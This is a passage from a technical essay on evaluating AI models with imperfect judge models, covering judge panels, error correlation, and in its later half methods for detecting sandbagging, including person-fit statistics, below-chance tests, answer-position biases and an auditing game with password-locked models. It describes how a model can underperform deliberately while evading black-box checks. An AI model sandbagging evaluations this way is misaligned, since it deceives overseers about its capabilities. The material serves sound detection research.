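1/(1 − ρ²) anchors

where ρ is the correlation between the subject being right and the reference marking it right. In the example ρ² is 0.17, so the 200 anchors are worth about 240.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this when scores are either right or wrong. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels, even if it marks millions of answers. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

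In practice, the gains were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Skipping the labels is also risky, even when a judge agrees well with people. Dorner and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a judge with 99% agreement can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than two percentage points.

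Later work has looked for favourable conditions but has not overturned the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) finds that an imperfect judge can considerably improve a test of whether a model meets a required standard, but much of the possible benefit depends on knowing the judge's error rates exactly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. Reliable outside knowledge of those rates could raise the gain above Dorner and colleagues' limit, since their proof assumes no such knowledge. But it is hard to see where that knowledge would come from for a new model on questions nobody can answer.

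### Panels of references

Regan and Haworth write that their theory works equally well with values averaged over a "jury of programs". An evaluator could average several reference models' scores, after putting them on a common scale, or choose the best answer by a vote among them. If nine references were each wrong on 20% of two-option questions and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 2%.

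Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies. Each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The models reached 72.0% accuracy by voting, and the best model alone reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by voting. On a second dataset, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 percentage points, but an evaluator needs the answer key to know which model is best.

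The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's judges had φ = 0.39, which makes nine of them worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, confirmed this with 32 judges, which were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes.

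Some of the disagreement with the key may be due to ambiguous sentences. But even on the questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing one model per company lowered the overall figure to 1.9.

Li and colleagues had more success by choosing members for their differences. In panels of five or seven, they replaced at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a broader measure of their diversity by 25 to 56%. They needed human labels to choose the replacements, so this method depends on anchors too.

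### Inferring the answer from several raters

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key. It starts with the majority vote as the provisional answer to each question. It then estimates how often each rater departs from those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the more reliable raters, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

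A simple case shows why this can work. If two raters have accuracies a and b on two-option questions and their errors are independent, their agreement rate A satisfies

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies, so we can't tell from their match rate whether the subject or the reference was wrong. Adding a third rater gives three equations with three unknowns, which we can solve. For example, if each pair agrees on 68% of questions, then (2a − 1)² = 2(0.68) − 1 = 0.36, where a is each rater's accuracy, so each is right 80% of the time.

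This works only if the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges were right on 71% of the safety pairs, but any two of them agreed on about 84% because they shared errors. The equation would estimate their accuracy at 91% from that agreement.

The consequences are worse for a good subject. Suppose an evaluator uses two of these judges and a subject that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. The subject agrees with each judge on 69% of the pairs, and the equations put its accuracy at 73%. The equations count its correct disagreements as errors because the two judges agree with each other.

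In Kohli's experiment, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below a plain majority vote. On the most favourable dataset, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to model the dependence directly. It argues that judges fail together because of overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Such a model can give less weight to judges that tend to agree, but the votes alone can't show whether a unanimous verdict is right. In Kohli's main dataset, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

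### Giving the reference more computation

Chess engines get stronger as they search deeper, so an evaluator might let the reference model reason for longer, or average its scores over many runs, and accept its ranking of the answers once the ranking stops changing.

Averaging nine independent runs cuts random error to a third, but it doesn't reduce errors that the reference repeats every time. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that verdicts varied about 13 times less between two runs of the same judge than between different judges. If two judges' rankings still differ after averaging, at least one ranking is wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with judges that favored long answers. More comparisons made the results converge, but on the wrong set of best answers.

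Longer reasoning could correct errors that averaging can't, but it can also reinforce them. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The judges are older models, so current ones may not lose accuracy in the same way.

Even in chess, a stable value can be wrong. Stockfish 6 gave Kramnik's losing capture against Anand a stable but wrong value until the search reached depth 15. A deep enough chess search does eventually reach checkmate or another certain result, but a model reasoning about an open question may never reach anything that settles it.

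A ranking that keeps changing is therefore more informative than one that has settled, because it shows that the reference is uncertain. The evaluator should mark the questions where this happens and report the results with and without them, since dropping them would leave mostly easy questions. The evaluator also has to test the reference on anchors at each level of computation to find out whether extra computation makes it more accurate.

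### Tasks with a mechanical checker

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Tests can run code and compare its output with the correct output, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. Like chess endgame tablebases, these checks replace the reference model's estimate with a fact. Dorner and colleagues' limit does not apply to them, because it assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

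The checker has to test the right thing. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended question.

The main drawback for rating is that a checker only shows whether an answer passes, so the evaluator can't fit s and c separately, as with an ordinary answer key. Counting the tests that a program fails gives a finer scale, but the count doesn't always reflect how serious the error is. A program with one misspelled name may fail all 100 tests, while a program built on a wrong method may fail only 30.

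A reference model can fill this gap by grading only the wrong answers. The checker decides which answers rank at the top, so the reference model's mistakes can no longer cause a correct answer to be counted as an error. The reference model's grades still affect s and c.

Checked tasks can also supply anchors that are too hard for people to label by hand. But these tasks are mostly code and mathematics, and a reference's error rate on them may be a poor predictor of its error rate on questions of strategy or scientific judgment.

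### One subject under two conditions

Comparing one subject's results under two conditions, such as two sets of instructions, asks less of the reference than estimating an accuracy. If errors are independent and e is the same in both conditions, the two-option formula gives

difference in match rate = (1 − 2e) × difference in accuracy

With e = 0.2, a fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70 appears as a fall in match rate from 0.74 to 0.62. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12 but keeps its sign. The sign stays the same for any e below one half, so the evaluator can tell which condition produced better answers without knowing e.

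When errors in the reference shrink a difference to 0.6 of its size, detecting it takes 1/0.6², or roughly 2.8, times as many questions. The factor is higher for very accurate subjects, because their match rates are closer to 50% than their accuracies are and so vary more by chance. It is about four for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%.

The difference in match rate can also keep its sign when errors are somewhat dependent. Each additional mistake in the worse condition lowers the match rate if the reference is right on that question and raises it if the reference makes the same mistake. The sign therefore stays the same as long as the reference makes fewer than half of the additional mistakes. With independent errors and e = 0.2, it makes a fifth of them.

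But the reference has to be equally reliable in both conditions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows what can happen when it isn't, in a comparison of two different models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers, and it underestimated Gemma's accuracy while overestimating Qwen's. Applying one shared Rogan–Gladen correction to both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

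One model's answers under two conditions should differ less than the answers of two different models, but new instructions can change the length and style of the answers, and both affect many judges' scores. Fixed answer options avoid this problem because the reference scores the same options in both conditions. For free answers, the evaluator should label a sample from each condition and check that the reference's sensitivity and specificity are similar. Even then, small gaps should be interpreted with caution. On mathematics questions, where the judge's reliability didn't clearly differ between the two models, the judge's scores turned a true 0.3-point lead for Gemma into a 4.6-point deficit.

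When experts can label some answers, they should start with the questions on which the subject's answer changed between conditions. Suppose the subject answers 900 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly in one condition and 700 in the other, with 220 answers going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The other 760 answers are the same in both conditions, so they don't affect the difference. Labelling the 240 changed answers therefore gives the exact accuracy gap on the 1,000 questions without using the reference.

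## Telling deliberate underperformance from weakness

A strong subject that imitates a weaker one perfectly gets the weaker one's rating, because the fit uses only the values of the options and the subject's choices. If a 2700-level subject picks each option exactly as often as the 1600 agent would, its match rate, average error, s and c will be the same as an honest 1600 player's, apart from chance variation. Asking more questions doesn't help, because both subjects' answers follow the same distribution. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs an expectation of the subject's ability from another source.

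Regan and Biswas explain how to build such a subject, though their aim was to make computer opponents more realistic. Programs usually play below full strength by cutting their search short. Regan and Biswas would instead let the program search long enough to value the moves reliably, calculate how likely a player of the desired rating is to choose each one, and pick a move at random with those probabilities. They expect the program to play inferior moves about as often as real players do, but warn that it may seem to have no plan because it chooses each move independently. An evaluator of AI models couldn't look for a missing plan in answers to separate exam questions, which don't require one.

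*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A model that gets every question wrong could therefore have a reward function that favours right answers and a bad planner, or a reward function that favours wrong answers and a good planner. More observations can't settle which, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would do. A preference for simple explanations can't settle it either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer.

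This result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how the agent plans. An evaluator can often assume that a model able to solve a problem in one setting can also solve it in another. *Propensities Please* (2026) relies on this because sandbagging is "measured relative to the model's capability which might be unknown". It presents harmless data-analysis questions to a model as a test of whether the model could falsify research results. The experimenters then train the model on invented documents that support this false description, and check whether its score falls once it believes them. A fall would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not whether it has done so on a real evaluation.

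### A subject that fails one question in ten on purpose

Cruder underperformance does leave traces. Suppose a 2700-level subject deliberately picks the worst option on 10% of questions and answers the rest honestly. In the three-move position used earlier, where the worst move has a scaled loss of 0.50, the subject looks much like the 1600 agent. The table also shows the result when the worst option has a loss of 2.0.

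| Subject | Loss of worst option | Best option (%) | Loss 0.10 (%) | Worst option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 agent | 0.50 | 60.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| 2700 agent, failing 10% on purpose | 0.50 | 61.5 | 27.9 | 10.6 |
| 1600 agent | 2.0 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 0.02 |
| 2700 agent, failing 10% on purpose | 2.0 | 61.7 | 28.3 | 10.0 |

When the worst option gets worse, the 1600 agent almost stops choosing it. Its exponent rises from 5.0 to 19.0, and 0.635 raised to the power 19 is about 0.0002. The other subject's deliberate failures stay at 10% because they don't depend on the size of the loss. From the first position to the second, the 1600 agent's average error falls from 0.071 to 0.037, while the other subject's rises from 0.081 to 0.228.

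Choices in a single position aren't enough to distinguish deliberate underperformance from weakness. With three options, two probabilities determine the third, so two parameters are enough to reproduce them all. In the first position, s = 0.114 and c = 0.29 fit the sandbagging subject's choices exactly. But in the second position, an agent with these values would pick the worst option only 1.7% of the time, or about 8 times in 500 questions. The subject picks it about 50 times, which is more than 14 standard deviations above the expected number.

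Fitting all the questions together hides most of this discrepancy. If the test has 500 questions of each kind, s = 0.091 and c = 0.16 reproduce the subject's overall match rate and average error, and the evaluator can convert them to a rating as usual. The fitted agent should pick the worst option on 15.1% of the questions where that option loses 0.50 and on 9.1% of those where it loses 2.0. The subject picks it on 10.6% and 10.0%. The first difference is 2.8 standard deviations, noticeable but much smaller than the 14 from fitting one kind of question and predicting the other. The low c is also a warning sign, since Regan and Haworth found no value below 0.43, even for players rated 1600.

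An evaluator should therefore group the questions by the size of the possible losses, fit s and c on some groups, and predict the choices in the others. Rating each group separately would show the same thing. A genuinely weak subject should get about the same rating in every group, whereas this one would do much worse than expected in groups where the worst option is disastrous.

One innocent explanation to rule out is that the subject sometimes misreads the question and answers at random. With three options, it would have to guess on 30% of questions to pick the worst option 10% of the time, and its choices would then be 58%, 32% and 10%, not far from the deliberate pattern. With ten options, it would have to guess on every question to pick the worst one that often. Longer lists of options therefore make it much easier to tell carelessness from deliberate failure.

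The other possible explanation is that the reference model is wrong, since its confident mistakes can make even a perfect subject appear to blunder. The evaluator has to check for the pattern on anchor items, whose answers are known, before attributing it to the subject. If it appears only on questions without a known answer, the reference model is the more likely cause.

### Testing one explanation against another

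An evaluator who can precisely describe both honest weakness and sandbagging can use a likelihood-ratio test to compare how probable the subject's answers are under each description. In the example above, the sandbagging subject's answers become 100 times as probable under the description of sandbagging as under the description of honest weakness. This takes about 600 questions on average if the worst option loses 0.50, and about nine if it loses 2.0.

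*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) studies this kind of test in simulations. An agent takes 50 tests of dangerous abilities, choosing each time among five actions whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4 points. If its total reaches a threshold, the developer shuts it down or retrains it. Otherwise it is released and can take the highest-scoring action for a fixed number of further steps. Under these rules, the agent's best strategy is to hold back during the tests. The paper compares this agent with an incompetent one that always takes the 2.4-point action, using 10,000 simulated runs of each.

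With a threshold of 500 points, the test distinguishes the sandbagging agent from the incompetent one almost perfectly, however long the sandbagging agent expects to be free. That threshold leaves room for several dangerous answers, and the sandbagging agent gives them. A threshold of 100 points allows only one answer of the most dangerous kind, which scores 90. The test is then almost useless once the sandbagging agent expects 100 steps of freedom, because the agent has to behave like the incompetent one nearly all the time to survive.

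Strict limits on dangerous abilities may therefore make sandbagging harder to detect. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the threshold is or how much freedom would follow. They acknowledge that an advanced agent might recognise the test itself and hold back less obviously. Real models are also weak in many ways, unlike the simulated incompetent agent, which is weak in exactly one, so the test depends on how well the evaluator describes honest weakness.

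### Person-fit statistics

Psychologists who design exams have long used methods called person-fit statistics to find answer patterns that don't fit a person's total score. A pupil who misses easy questions and gets hard ones right may have copied some answers or stopped paying attention.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply the idea to language models. They gave 192 models the questions of eight safety benchmarks and described the chance of passing a question by

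P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance rises near that difficulty. As in Rasch models, the difficulties come from the other test takers' results, so this method needs no reference model to estimate losses, only a pass-or-fail judgment of each answer.

The person-fit statistic l_z takes the logarithm of the probability of a model's pattern of passes and failures, subtracts the value expected at the model's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, a model might have a 90% chance on each of two easy questions and a 10% chance on each of two hard ones. Passing only the easy ones gives l_z = 0.7, while passing only the hard ones gives −6.0, though both score two out of four.

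For the sandbagging experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 questions from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a model passes by refusing. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This hid how readily the models comply with harmful requests, and it raised their scores instead of lowering them. The instruction to be cautious applied to every question (uniform), only to the category of harm where models usually did worst (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). Each version had three framings, such as a persona or an incentive. The cutoff for l_z flagged 10% of the 171 models given no such instructions.

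| Where the model was cautious | Flagged, plain instruction | Flagged, persona | Flagged, incentive | All runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90 |
| After a trigger phrase only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97 |
| Every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35 |

The test caught nearly all the selective sandbagging but missed most of the uniform sandbagging, again because of the identification limit. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere gives much the same pattern of answers as a naturally more cautious model, so the fit assigns it a different θ.

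Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model fills much of this gap. On a test of only 40 questions, it caught 84% of the uniform runs. The two methods together caught between 94% and 97% of each kind. The earlier estimate serves as a baseline, like a chess player's expected rating, so it helps only if the model behaved normally when the evaluator made that estimate.

A false-positive rate of 10% is also high for an accusation. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively and the test catches 90% of them, testing 1,000 models would flag nine sandbaggers and 99 honest models. Adding the second method can only increase the number of false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy choice about how many honest models an auditor is willing to re-examine. They note that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch than models instructed to do so.

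The same calculation would work for s and c. It would add up the logarithms of the fallible agent's probability of making each choice, instead of using passes and failures. Choosing a disastrous option with a predicted probability of 1.7% contributes −4.1 to the total, compared with −0.4 for choosing the best one. A few disastrous choices would make the whole pattern improbable. No one appears to have tried this on AI answers, and its false-positive rate would depend on how well the double-log formula describes models that aren't deliberately underperforming.

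### Scoring worse than chance

A person who guesses every answer on a test with ten options per question should get about 10% right. Anyone who scores far lower must be recognising at least some of the right answers and avoiding them. Psychologists use this reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss, usually with questions that have only two options.

Testing for below-chance performance fits the chess method well, because no values of s and c can give the best of ten options a probability below 10%. The test needs anchor items with known answers, since on questions without a key, a match rate below chance might only mean that the reference model is usually wrong.

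*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether sandbagging language models would score below chance. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. They answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately and answer like a much weaker model. Cacioli preregistered the analysis and planned to continue with the method only if accuracy under that instruction fell significantly below chance (10%) in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

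No model scored below chance. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama in law. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions. Llama followed it, and its accuracy fell in every subject (from 49% to 30% in economics, for example) but stayed well above chance.

Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers when told, more specifically, to choose the option least likely to be correct. They got only 2.4% to 5.4% right in physics, psychology and economics, but were close to chance in law, at 12.0% and 8.4%. Llama stayed above 10% in every subject even with this instruction. These models evidently handle an instruction to pick wrong answers differently from an instruction to do badly.

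Even a capable sandbagger would rarely score below chance, because it has no reason to go that low. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 82% on a ten-option test. To score below 10%, it would have to deliberately fail more than 90% of the questions it knows. It can stay under a limit of 50% without approaching chance. Cacioli notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who fake impairment, so a score at or above chance is weak evidence of honesty.

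Comparing scores on easy and hard questions may help reveal deliberate underperformance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* describes a 100-question test that ranged from questions even impaired patients could answer to questions healthy people could only guess. Honest performance declines gradually as the questions get harder. People who were faking scored below chance on the easy questions and rose towards chance on the hard ones, where they no longer knew which answer to avoid. An evaluator could look for the same pattern after sorting anchor items by their difficulty for models with no incentive to underperform.

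### Favourite answer positions

Llama's wrong answers in Cacioli's experiment had a different pattern. When told to underperform, it chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time, although its honest answers fell almost evenly across the ten letters. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points despite the instruction to underperform.

A simple measure of this is the normalised entropy of the chosen positions:

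H = −Σ f_i ln f_i / ln n

where f_i is the share of answers in position i and n is the number of positions. H is 1 when the subject uses all positions equally and 0 when it always uses the same one. For Llama it fell from 0.98 to 0.79.

The benchmark lists the options in a fixed order, so its wrong answers in positions E and F might have been especially tempting. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated each question's list of options by a random number of places. Llama still chose E 50% of the time, compared with 51% in the original order. Its accuracy was 72% when the right answer was in position E and 4% when it was in position A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

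The main test Cacioli registered was nevertheless inconclusive. To meet its threshold, Llama had to choose the same letter before and after the move on more than half of the questions, and it did so on 37%. That threshold was probably too high. Two unrelated sets of answers with these shares for E, F and the other letters would agree on about 31% of questions, so 37% is only slightly more than the general preference for E would produce. Llama favoured certain positions overall, but its choice of letter on each question still depended partly on the content.

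Position tests need neither an answer key nor a reference model, so they work even on questions nobody can answer. They also complement the rating, because when the options are shuffled, a model that always answers E and one that guesses at random look the same in the rating. The evaluator should therefore record the letter of each answer as well as its content.

But this evidence comes from one small model that followed one very explicit instruction. Cacioli doesn't know how often other kinds of pressure would cause the same shift in an honest model, and expects the test to become less useful as models become more sophisticated. A model that chooses plausible wrong answers by their content need not favour any answer position.

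### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports the most realistic test so far of whether evaluators can catch a sandbagging model. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

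The red team trained two of the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that the models still had the ability, and each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team. The tasks included difficult science questions, programming, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses. The blue team could also study a small model it knew was honest.

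To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that any honest model was. It also had to give understandable evidence. It had 160 person-hours before it was allowed to train the models and 80 more after. The table shows its confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training access (%) | With training access (%) |
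|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Honest | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Honest | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it declared Cedar the only model fit for release. Its one correct classification in that phase was partly luck, because the team was more suspicious of Oak's work on a set of reasoning problems, where Oak was doing its best, than of its work on the hacking challenges.

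Taylor and colleagues conclude that imitating a weaker model defeated the black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, these methods had mostly worked, though one sandbagging model went undetected. An intrinsic performance rating is also a black-box method, and a good enough imitation would leave it nothing to detect. The blue team didn't fit s and c or use a person-fit statistic, so the game doesn't show whether these would have detected small flaws in the imitation.

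Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the blue team already had, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team wrongly expected more of it and was 95% sure that it was sandbagging. An evaluator who predicts ability from a model's size could make the same mistake with z-scores.

Methods that look inside the model did somewhat better. The blue team's probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model. But the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

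Training worked best. A single correct demonstration of a task brought both sandbagging models to full performance on that task, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges and so missed Oak. Comparing a model's scores before and after such training is a form of the two-condition comparison. But some honest models improved as well, so a rise in score alone doesn't prove sandbagging. The evaluator would need to know how much honest models usually gain.

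The game had only one blue team and ten models, counting the trial, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. Both sandbagging models in the final game also came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than ones that start sandbagging by accident, while password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore.

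For deciding on safeguards, the higher score after training may matter more than the reason for the lower one, since it shows what the model can do. However, this training requires a correct demonstration. Every task in the game had an answer that someone could check, but the evaluator has no correct demonstration to use when nobody knows the best answer.
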